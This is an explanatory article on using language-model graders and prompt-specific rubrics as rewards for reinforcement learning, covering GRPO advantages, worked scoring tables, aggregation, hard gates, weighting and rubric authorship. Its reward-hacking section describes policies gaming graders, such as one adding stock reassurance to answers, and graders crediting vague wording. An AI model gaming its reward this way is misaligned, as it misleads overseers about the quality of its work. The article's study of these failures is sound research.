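# Rubric grading by language models as a training reward: how it works, how it fails, and whether it reduces hallucination

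## What is rubric grading, and what does it replace?

In rubric grading, a second language model checks a language model's answer against a list of criteria and decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. Researchers first used these scores to compare finished models. Since 2025, many have also used them to train models, mainly on tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

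The model in training is the *policy*, and the model that judges its answers is the *grader*, which many papers call a verifier or a judge. The list is the *rubric*, and each item on it is a *criterion*. A rubric is usually written for a single prompt (the question or instruction given to the policy). The word "rubric" comes from education, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, borrow that field's distinction between levels of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no statement. Rubrics used as training rewards are usually atomic.

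### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program or another model scores each response. The training algorithm then makes the high-scoring responses slightly more likely and the low-scoring ones slightly less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. The policy can learn without being shown good answers, as long as it occasionally produces one by chance and that answer scores higher than the others.

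*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training the R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, with 16 responses sampled for each of 32 questions at every step. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the responses to one prompt with each other. A response with reward r gets the "advantage" (r − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal. One reason to use a reward with intermediate values is that it can still distinguish between 16 imperfect answers. The objective also includes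 a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's word probabilities drift away from those of a reference copy, usually the model that training started from.

DeepSeek's scores for mathematics and code came from programs. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases checked the code. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A few months earlier, *Tulu 3* (2024) had introduced the usual name for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes.

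The approach needs an answer key or a test suite, and most requests to language models come with neither. Two good answers to a medical question may share almost no wording, so a program that compares wording with a reference answer will reject sound advice. A research report has no single final answer to check, and it can be entirely true and still omit the most important finding. An essay has no correct version to compare it with. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that a grader of open-ended medical and scientific answers has to weigh factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and the quality of the reasoning all at once.

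### Three verdicts on one response

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a training question that shows what a rubric adds. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer multiplies the base deficit, body weight and 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 to begin with, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Four of the rubric's seven items are shown below with their weights, applied to two invented responses.

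| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies and applies the correct formula | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains that the first dose is only partial, to avoid overcorrection | 4 | not met | not met |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | met | not met |
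| Weighted share of criteria met | 16 in total | 12/16 = 0.75 | 5/16 = 0.31 |

Response A calculates 780, notes that the acidosis is severe and needs care, and recommends 150 without explaining the gap between the two numbers. A *binary reward* that compares only the final dose with the reference gives it 1, the same as a response that explains everything. A *holistic score* is a single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues tested one as a baseline by prompting the grader to rate the response from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), without further guidance. Response A might get a 7, but a reader couldn't tell from the number why it lost three points. With the rubric score of 0.75, the reader can also see that the response lost points for the missing explanation.

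Response B calculates 780 and tells the doctor to give all of it, which is about five times the dose the reference recommends. The binary reward is 0, but the rubric still gives 0.31. If the other responses in its group score lower, GRPO will make Response B more likely. Partial credit can help a policy reach a good answer through a series of partly good ones, but it can also reward an answer that nobody should follow.

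Response A's score also involved a judgment call that the table doesn't show. Response A includes a remark that the case needs care, and a lenient grader could count that as the missing explanation and give a perfect score. Answer matching leaves no room for such leniency, but it can be too strict and might reject "between 100 and 200".

### Who judges, and what form the verdict takes

Answer matching and rubric scoring differ in two independent ways that are easily confused. The judge can be a program or a model, and the verdict on a response can be a single bit or a score built from many criteria. Holistic scores need a separate row because they take intermediate values without listing any criteria.

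| Form of the verdict | A program judges | A model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bit | Answer matching; passing a test suite | All-or-nothing fact check |
| One overall number | Share of words in the right language | Holistic score from 1 to 10 |
| Many criteria, combined | Sum of separate programmed checks | Rubric score |

Programmed rewards can also be graded or combine several checks. To stop the later R1 model from mixing languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, a graded score that requires no model to compute. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted programmed checks, one for the right answer and one for the right format.

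The all-or-nothing fact check best shows why the choice of judge needs to be separated from the choice between binary and graded rewards. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) retrieve passages relevant to a prompt from web pages and give them to a grader, which checks the policy's whole response for contradictions with them. The reward is 1 if the grader finds none and 0 if it finds any, so a single false date in a page of otherwise accurate biography reduces the reward to 0 if the grader catches it. The grader is a fallible model, but the reward is still binary, as it is when a maths answer is marked right or wrong. Chen, Asai and colleagues chose a binary reward because, they argue, partial credit encourages changes of style that mislead a graded scoring function.

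Gunjal and colleagues formally connect the opposite corners by treating answer matching as a rubric with a single criterion, of weight 1, that a program can check. A rubric's individual verdicts are usually binary too, and the score becomes graded only when they are added up. Some designs blur the distinction between the rows further, for instance by showing the grader the full rubric and asking for a single rating.

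A study that compares rubric scores with answer matching changes both the judge and the form of the verdict, so either could cause a difference in results. Isolating the effect of the form requires keeping the judge fixed. Chen, Asai and their co-authors come close to this. They compare their one-bit reward with a graded reward, which is the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports, and use the same model, Qwen3-32B, as the checker for both. The comparison is still imperfect because the model checks the whole response in one pass for the one-bit reward but checks each claim separately for the graded one.

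### From human preferences to rubrics for single prompts

Before rubrics, the standard reward for open-ended tasks came from human preferences. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people marked the better of two responses, a *reward model* learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained against the reward model's score. The method works for any task on which people can express a preference, but the reasons for those preferences are hidden in the reward model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that even when developers publish them, nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect. Gunjal and colleagues add that such reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

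Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, replaced part of the human labelling with 16 written principles, all concerned with harmlessness. Their model produced two responses to each harmful or provocative prompt. The researchers gave a second model the pair and one randomly drawn principle, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as a training label. They mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train an ordinary reward model. The principles therefore affected the policy only indirectly, because a learned model still scored its responses during training with a single number.

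Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI objected that principles this general leave the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), they broke a safety policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as that a response contains a short apology or uses judgmental language about the user. They argued that language models classify one specific thing more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response, whereas Sparrow, an earlier dialogue system that also used separate rules, had relied on people to label violations. A linear formula with fitted weights combined the probabilities into a score, which was added to the score from a helpfulness reward model during training. Mean accuracy on the statements was 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the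 largest. On a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests, the model trained this way scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained with human safety labels.

This method already works much like rubric grading, except that its criteria aren't specific to each question. Mu and colleagues had one set of rules for requests the model should refuse flatly, another for those it should refuse gently, and a third for those it should answer, and they applied the same rules to every prompt within a class. That suits safety, where good refusals look much alike, but not medicine, where the content of a good answer changes with each patient.

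Prompt-specific rubrics arrived as a training reward in 2025. Cameron R. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, doubts that any one paper deserves the credit, since researchers had been giving model judges steadily more detailed instructions, and benchmarks such as HealthBench already used physicians' criteria for individual medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics for training, with roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric of about seven or eight items. For comparison, they also tried the older style of grading, in which every response was judged on the same four criteria of being correct, complete, concise and useful. This fixed list did not mention specifics such as bicarbonate or a safe first dose, and it did worse as a reward.

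Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use probability notation to distinguish a constitution from a prompt-specific rubric. A constitution is a prior P(R), a distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the prompt. A prompt-specific rubric is a draw from P(R | x), the distribution once the prompt x is known. The notation is loose, since most systems write one rubric per prompt and never compute a distribution, but it shows that the two are the same kind of object and differ in how much their author knew about the question. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the added detail of prompt-specific rubrics comes with a strong dependence on the quality of the grader.

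### Reward hacking and hallucination

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a narrower definition from Skalse and colleagues, which covers only cases where the true objective gets worse. Reward hacking predates rubrics. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long against their reward model, the policy began adding stock reassurance that users were "valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because of this risk, and in the last training stage of R1 it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

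Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways rubric grading can go wrong. The grader can make a mistake, as when it credits Response A with an explanation that isn't there, or it can apply every criterion correctly while the rubric itself leaves something out. A better grader helps with grading mistakes but does little about an incomplete rubric.

A *hallucination* is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the available sources. Researchers commonly distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt or material supplied in it, from extrinsic ones, which misstate facts about the wider world. Suppose Response A also warned of a drug interaction that does not exist. Its score would stay at 0.75, because none of the four criteria in the table concerns drug interactions. A rubric can include an item against factual errors, and the fixed list that Gunjal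 and colleagues tried begins with one. The grader must then recognize the false claim from what it already knows, unless it is also given sources to check.

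## How do verdicts on many criteria become one reward?

Grading with a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but the training algorithm needs one number for each response. Most systems take a weighted average. The weights and the treatment of errors affect which responses the policy learns to repeat, even when the grader makes no mistakes.

### The weighted sum and its variants

In the usual method, which Gunjal and colleagues call *explicit aggregation*, the grader judges each of the k criteria separately and records each verdict c as 1 (met) or 0 (not met). With weights w, the reward is

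r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. If the rubric has only one criterion, with weight 1, and a program checks it, the formula reduces to r = c₁, which is an ordinary verifiable reward.

Some criteria describe faults, such as recommending a dangerous dose, and rubric writers often give these negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues award a fault's weight to every response that avoids the fault:

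r = (weights of good properties present + weights of faults avoided) / (total of all weights, ignoring signs)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a formula that subtracts points for faults instead:

r = (weights of good properties present − weights of faults present) / (total of positive weights), with anything below 0 raised to 0

Under GRPO, the choice between the two scores matters only when a score would fall below 0 and is raised to 0. All the responses in a group face the same rubric, so the subtracting score is the other score multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, and GRPO cancels both changes when it standardises the group. Raising negative scores to 0 loses information, because a response that offers only a falsehood then gets the same score as one that offers nothing. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by wording criteria about errors as things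 to avoid, for example "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns points for meeting them.

In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads the whole rubric, including a label for how important each item is, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. They tell the grader to consider all the items together and to give lower ratings to responses that violate several. The grader decides how to weigh a missing essential point against two optional extras. This version did best overall in their experiments, and they warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle. But like any holistic score, the rating doesn't show which criteria lowered it. With 16 responses to a prompt and only ten possible ratings, some responses must tie.

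### A worked example

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies GRPO's advantage, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation, unchanged to rubric scores. The algorithm multiplies each response's advantage by a ratio, the response's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these products. A cap on the ratio limits how much the policy can gain from any single response. Rewards affect the update only through the advantages, so a score of 0.66 gives a response a positive advantage if the group mean is lower and a negative one if it is higher.

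For training, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. As a hypothetical example, suppose a grader correctly judges four responses against a rubric with one item of each type, where the pitfall item is "contains nothing false".

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essential point (1.0) | met | met | met | not met |
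| Important detail (0.7) | met | not met | met | not met |
| Optional extra (0.3) | met | not met | met | not met |
| Contains nothing false (0.9) | met | met | not met | met |
| Rubric score (out of 2.9) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Advantage from the rubric score | 1.38 | −0.04 | 0.11 | −1.45 |
| Advantage if only "meets everything" earns 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Advantage if "says nothing false" earns 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 |

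The rubric scores have a mean of 0.664 and a standard deviation of 0.244. Response C contains a falsehood but scores higher than Response B, which is accurate and shorter. C gains 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 for its extra detail, slightly more than the 0.9 it loses for the falsehood. Training therefore makes C a little more likely and B a little less likely. The penalty is the same for one falsehood as for ten, because both fail the same rubric item.

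The last two rows use binary rewards. "Meets everything" rewards only A, so the policy can't learn that B is better than D. "Says nothing false" gives C the lowest advantage, but it gives D the same advantage as A, even though D leaves out everything the user needed. All three rewards use the same verdicts from the same grader, so the rows differ only because of the form of the reward.

### The case for partial credit

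If the group had contained only B, C and D, "meets everything" would have given all three 0 and therefore no training signal, while rubric scores would still have separated them. If each response has a 1% chance of meeting every criterion, 92% of groups of eight contain no response that does, so all eight get 0. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists varied rewards within a group as a requirement of its reward design, along with partial credit.

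Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues make the same case for rubrics as a source of partial credit in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a binary reward has two levels, whereas a rubric can have as many as there are patterns of verdicts, provided that no two patterns add up to the same score. The four criteria above have 16 patterns and 14 different scores. One of the two ties is awkward because a response that misses the essential point but meets the other three criteria scores 0.66, the same as B.

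*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small programming experiment that isolates the effect of partial credit, because programs did all the judging. A simple policy had to complete a FizzBuzz program, which prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Sixty checks compared the program's output with the right one for each input from 1 to 60. The goal was a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program. With GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward, the policy never reached that goal within 512,000 attempts. When the reward was the share of checks passed, it reached the goal in 7 of 15 runs.

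The same experiment also shows that a high average can hide near-certain failure on one check. With 3 and 11 as the two numbers, the policy trained on partial credit was passing 98% of the checks after 153,600 attempts, but it had only a 0.03% chance of passing the check for 33, the one input in the range that is a multiple of both. It therefore had almost no chance of writing a correct program, yet fixing this failure would have raised its reward by less than two percentage points.

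Yamashita and colleagues' own method compares two responses check by check, without adding up the checks. It uses the comparison only if one response passes every check the other passes and at least one more. In the worked example, A beats the other three and B beats D, but B and C are left unranked because each passes a check that the other fails. In the FizzBuzz task, this method reached the goal in all 15 runs, after roughly 100,000 attempts on average.

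### The case against it

The main objection to partial credit is that GRPO can turn a small difference in scores, which may be only a grading mistake, into a large advantage. Suppose all four responses meet every criterion, but the grader overlooks the optional extra in one of them. That response scores 0.90 and the others score 1.00. Its advantage is −1.73, the same as Response C got for its falsehood under the "says nothing false" reward. The size of the difference cancels out whenever one response in a group of four differs and the other three tie.

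*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation does harm when the noise is large compared with the real differences between responses. Leaving out the division improved results when the rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards.

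Binary rewards limit this amplification. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all eight are the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) concludes that dividing by this standard deviation can change their relative scale by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. In that paper's recommendation task, an item that one of 40 responders named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One training run with fractional rewards diverged, but another, which used a different model and a length control, trained normally, so the paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case.

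Graders make mistakes often enough to affect the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of verdicts and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. If errors were independent, GPT-OSS-120B would get all 16 verdicts in the worked example right only about 27% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 5%. A single error can reverse a result. If the grader missed the optional extra in Response C, C's score would fall to 0.59, its advantage would turn negative, and B's would turn positive. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points to a similar danger from graders that score the same content differently when its presentation changes.

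Longer rubrics reduce the effect of grading errors somewhat, since independent errors on separate criteria partly cancel in the average, as Bhattarai and colleagues point out. But a grader that gives credit for vague wording will probably do so on many criteria at once, and those errors add up. Partial credit is safest when the differences between responses' scores are large compared with the weight of a single wrong verdict.

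### When one error overrides the score

Under a weighted sum, a response's strengths can make up for any fault. A *hard gate* prevents this for selected errors. If the grader finds one, the response gets a fixed low reward, whatever else it contains.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a forecasting system that uses a gate. Its agent searches the web for evidence about a future event, such as whether a company's earnings will exceed a certain figure, and then gives a probability. Because the outcome may take weeks to arrive, and a badly reasoned forecast can still turn out right, a grader judges each stretch of the agent's research without knowing the outcome. The grader gives a mark of 0, 1 or 2 on each of 15 items, which cover the agent's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and running notes.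 The rubric score U is the average of these marks, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The grader also looks for five fatal violations:

- a fabricated or untraceable fact
- invented or distorted content in the agent's notes
- a switch to a different event or date
- use of an outcome that is already known
- an invalid set of probabilities

The reward is U if the grader finds none of these and −1 if it finds any. U is never below 0, so thorough research with one fabricated fact always ranks below poor research with no violations. Lesser flaws, such as shallow searching, only lower U.

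If we apply the same rule to the worked example and treat any falsehood as a fatal violation, C's reward falls from 0.69 to −1. The advantages become 1.00 for A, 0.55 for B, −1.64 for C and 0.09 for D. B now clearly beats C. But C's penalty also pulls the group mean below D's reward, so D's advantage goes from strongly negative to slightly positive. Training now makes D slightly more likely, although D is as unhelpful as before.

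A gate also increases the penalty for a false alarm. If the grader wrongly reports a falsehood in Response A, the weighted sum drops from 1.00 to 0.69, while the gated reward drops from 1 to −1. Chai and colleagues instruct their grader to report a violation only when it is directly visible, and not to assume that the agent made up a fact just because the source is missing from the text it can see, since the system discards old search results. After training with GRPO, the mean squared error of the agent's probabilities on the ForecastBench forecasting benchmark fell from 0.192 to 0.176. Chai and colleagues did not report results without the gate, so how much it contributed to the improvement is unknown.

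*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder gate. Its criteria can be partly met, and the whole reward falls to 0 if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria, so that a response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the essential point and "contains nothing false" form one group, and the important detail and optional extra form another. The scores are then 1.00 for A, 0.66 for B, 0.34 for C and 0 for D, which puts B ahead of C and keeps D last.

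Larger groups of criteria bring back the weakness of binary rewards. In the same paper, when all the criteria were merged into a single all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of the response groups sampled in training received identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

### Where the weights come from

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of weights: the rubric's designers can set them, or a system can learn them from human preferences, derive them from correlations between criteria, or adjust them during training. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the weights along with the criteria, giving essential items 5 and pitfalls −1 or −2. For training, they replaced these numbers with four values of their own, which make pitfalls count nearly as much as essential items.

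In the worked example, any weight above 1.0 for "contains nothing false" would put B ahead of C, but that fix would fail if the rubric rewarded one more important detail. Precise weights may also matter less than they appear to. On a test set of 1,000 medical prompts, a policy trained without importance labels scored 38.8%, while one trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%. Training with only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%.

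A criterion's influence also depends on how well the grader can judge it. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score the grader gives when a response truly meets the criterion, minus the average when it doesn't. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose "contains nothing false" has a stated weight of 0.9, and the grader passes 95% of accurate responses but also 60% of those containing a falsehood. The gain is 0.35, so the effective weight is only about 0.3. A rubric that appears to penalise false statements heavily can therefore barely penalise them in training, because the grader misses most of them.

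These gains vary widely in practice. With the small model Mistral-7B as grader, Fan and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.71 for yes-or-no verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. Rescaling every criterion to equalize the gains made the rankings worse, even with the true labels available. When they used the grader's confidence as the score, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%, partly because rescaling magnifies the noise in criteria that the grader judges poorly. Replacing the confidence scores with yes-or-no verdicts reduced the share far more, to 31%. Such verdicts produce many ties, and a tie between responses of different quality counted as a failure. Their method keeps the confidence scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

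Fixed weights also don't account for how criteria depend on one another. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that recommends the full dose could still earn points for explaining why the first dose should be small. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this by mapping the dependencies between criteria and adjusting the scores before adding them up.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a method from educational testing. The method assumes that each response has a hidden quality z and that its chance of meeting a criterion is Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is a standard S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which that chance reaches 50%, and a controls how sharply the chance rises with quality. A second network predicts a and b from the text of the criterion, and the reward is the value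 of z that best fits all the verdicts. Two responses that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards. In a comparison with one training run per method, the share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher for the policy trained this way than for one trained with standard GRPO.

This approach assumes that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion. That may not hold for a criterion about false statements, because a longer answer can meet more content criteria but also has more chances to include an error.

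### What the grading costs

Shan and Shao note that explicit aggregation needs one grader call per criterion for each response, while implicit aggregation needs only one per response. With Gunjal and colleagues' 16 responses per prompt and average of 7.5 criteria, explicit aggregation takes an average of 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 for implicit aggregation. Having the grader return all its separate verdicts in a single call keeps the weighted sum and also needs only one call per response.

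*MatrixReward* (2026) measured this saving with a grader that compares responses in pairs. The grader took 112 calls per group of responses to judge each criterion separately, and 28 to judge all the criteria at once. Judging them at once used 74% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), and the trained policy averaged 62.2 over four benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for separate judging.

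Grading all the criteria in one call doesn't always save so much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that making a separate call for each criterion raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests. They still prefer separate calls for their main results because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others.

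Another way to reduce judging is to skip criteria that would add little information. Yazdani and colleagues use their estimates of a and b to choose the next criterion to judge, according to how much they are likely to learn from its verdict about the current responses. With half the criteria judged, the policy scored within 0.1 percentage points of one trained with standard GRPO on the full rubric.

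## Who writes the criteria, and what makes them useful?

A rubric can reward only what its author includes. Experts such as physicians write some rubrics, but language models write most of those used in training. These rubrics depend heavily on what the model writing them is given. It may get only the question, or also a good answer, several answers of different quality, or the latest answers from the model being trained.

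### Expert authors

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading a model's reply to each one. A model gets an overall score and a score on each of five axes, including accuracy, completeness and communication quality. Some criteria describe harmful replies and carry negative points, so the overall score can fall below zero. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of −13.0 for one open-source search agent.

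Writing separate criteria for every conversation is slow, but the detail is useful. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written criteria at several levels of detail. Criteria specific to one question were the most accurate for picking a good response over one that a model had written to fit randomly chosen criteria.

Experts can also anticipate mistakes and write criteria that penalize them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* includes a chemistry question about making a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a simple two-carbon compound. The expert's 20 criteria deduct five points if "The response claims aldol condensation for glyoxal" and ten if it proposes a geometrically impossible molecule. For that project, people wrote about 60,000 criteria covering roughly 4,200 prompts.

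### Working from a reference answer or a search

A cheaper way to use expert knowledge is to give a language model a trusted answer and have it write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o or o3-mini each question with its reference answer and had the model write 7 to 20 criteria that a grader could judge without outside knowledge. In the bicarbonate example, the first dose of about 150 milliequivalents appears in the reference answer but not in the question. Policies trained on these rubrics did about as well as those trained on physicians' rubrics, as a later section discusses.

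These criteria miss whatever the reference answer omits. If it omits a newer treatment, a response that recommends that treatment may earn nothing for it. Shao and colleagues raise this objection for research questions, where the facts change and a model's own knowledge is out of date. Their system, DR Tulu, is a "deep research" agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, they search the web with each question, and GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria from the results. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this further by having an agent research the question and collect evidence before any criteria are written.

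To test whether searching helps, Shao and colleagues trained the same model for 500 steps on each of three kinds of fixed criteria. Before training, the model averaged 54.7 across four benchmarks. After training, it averaged 54.8 with one general grading prompt for all questions, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on search results. The differences are small, but the training was short, and the results fit the researchers' explanation that a rubric helps most when its writer has information that the policy lacked while answering.

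### Comparing better and worse responses

A model can also write criteria by comparing responses to the same prompt. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a model a prompt with responses ranked from best to worst and have it write criteria that explain the ranking. These include *hard rules*, which state the prompt's explicit requirements, and *principles*, which describe more general qualities.

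In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both satisfy the hard rule, which requires a negative sentence, but only the preferred response satisfies the principle that it should "preserve the original meaning and intent of the sentence while negating it". A model that saw only the request might not have written that principle.

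Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics by having the same model use each one to judge the responses again in pairs. They discard a rubric if the model's choices match the original ranking in fewer than half of the pairs, and they also drop any pair where its choice contradicts the ranking. The resulting dataset covers about 35,700 prompts. The filter catches rubrics that favor lower-ranked responses, but it tests each rubric on the same responses used to write it, so a criterion based on an accidental difference between them can pass. Many of the rankings also came from automated reward models, whose preferences the rubrics may repeat.

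Liu and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to choose between responses using them. Together they averaged 70.1 on ten measures of picking the better response, compared with 57.7 when the untrained model did both jobs. Training changed both the writer and the judge, so we can't tell how much of the 12.4-point gain came from the comparisons. When the system chose the preferred responses for training a policy, the policy's HealthBench score rose only from 21.6 to 23.8.

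Comparing responses reveals their differences, but not the requirements that they all meet or all miss. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) therefore has its model write criteria from the instruction alone, and keeps functional requirements that no pair of responses would reveal. *QUBRIC* (2026) combines the two approaches by prompting its model to compare a stronger and a weaker response, extract the user's explicit constraints, and treat content common to both responses as probably essential. Treating shared content this way is risky because two models can make the same mistake.

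### RubricHub's three stages

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Medicine and science each make up 27% of the set, and the rest covers instruction following, writing and chat.

Li and colleagues first give a model the question, a reference response and a set of principles for good criteria. They include the response because models given only the question tend to write criteria that are generic or have little to do with real answers. The model then writes 3 to 25 criteria with weights from 0 to 10.

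Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write such lists separately, and a model then merges them. It is told to combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. "Check spelling" and "check grammar" stay separate, as do a general requirement and a stricter version of it. If two combined criteria have different weights, the merged criterion keeps the higher one. This process keeps one model's blind spots from shaping the whole rubric, but it makes the rubric long.

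The last stage makes the rubric harder. A model compares two responses that already score well and adds strict criteria that only the better one should pass. In Li and colleagues' example, a check that code is correct becomes a check that it handles an edge case within a certain running time. The finished medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria per prompt. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, scores about 60% of the available points on average.

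Li and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, by reinforcement learning on four versions of the rubrics to measure what each stage adds. The model scored 22.8 on HealthBench before training.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 writes them directly | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding the merger of several models' lists | 65.0 | 75.6 |
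| Adding harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helped, but the simplest version already produced most of the improvement on HealthBench, and the full pipeline scored 5.3 points higher than that version. The choice of grader mattered about as much. With the full rubrics, replacing the large grader with a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the score from 66.2 to 60.3. Adding criteria that penalise faults lowered it from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to graders' poor accuracy on such criteria, so they use only criteria with positive weights.

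Their best model reached 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger model from 2025. Their model had an extra training step before reinforcement learning. GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each of a sample of prompts, and the model learned to imitate about 30,000 of the answers that scored best on the rubrics. Imitation alone brought it to 44.4, so most of the improvement still came from reinforcement learning.

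Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and trained on both versions. The new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. The questions were the same, so the rubrics must account for the difference. But the pipeline that wrote them may not be the reason, because the original rubrics were much shorter and came from GPT-4o, an older model.

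### What makes a criterion usable

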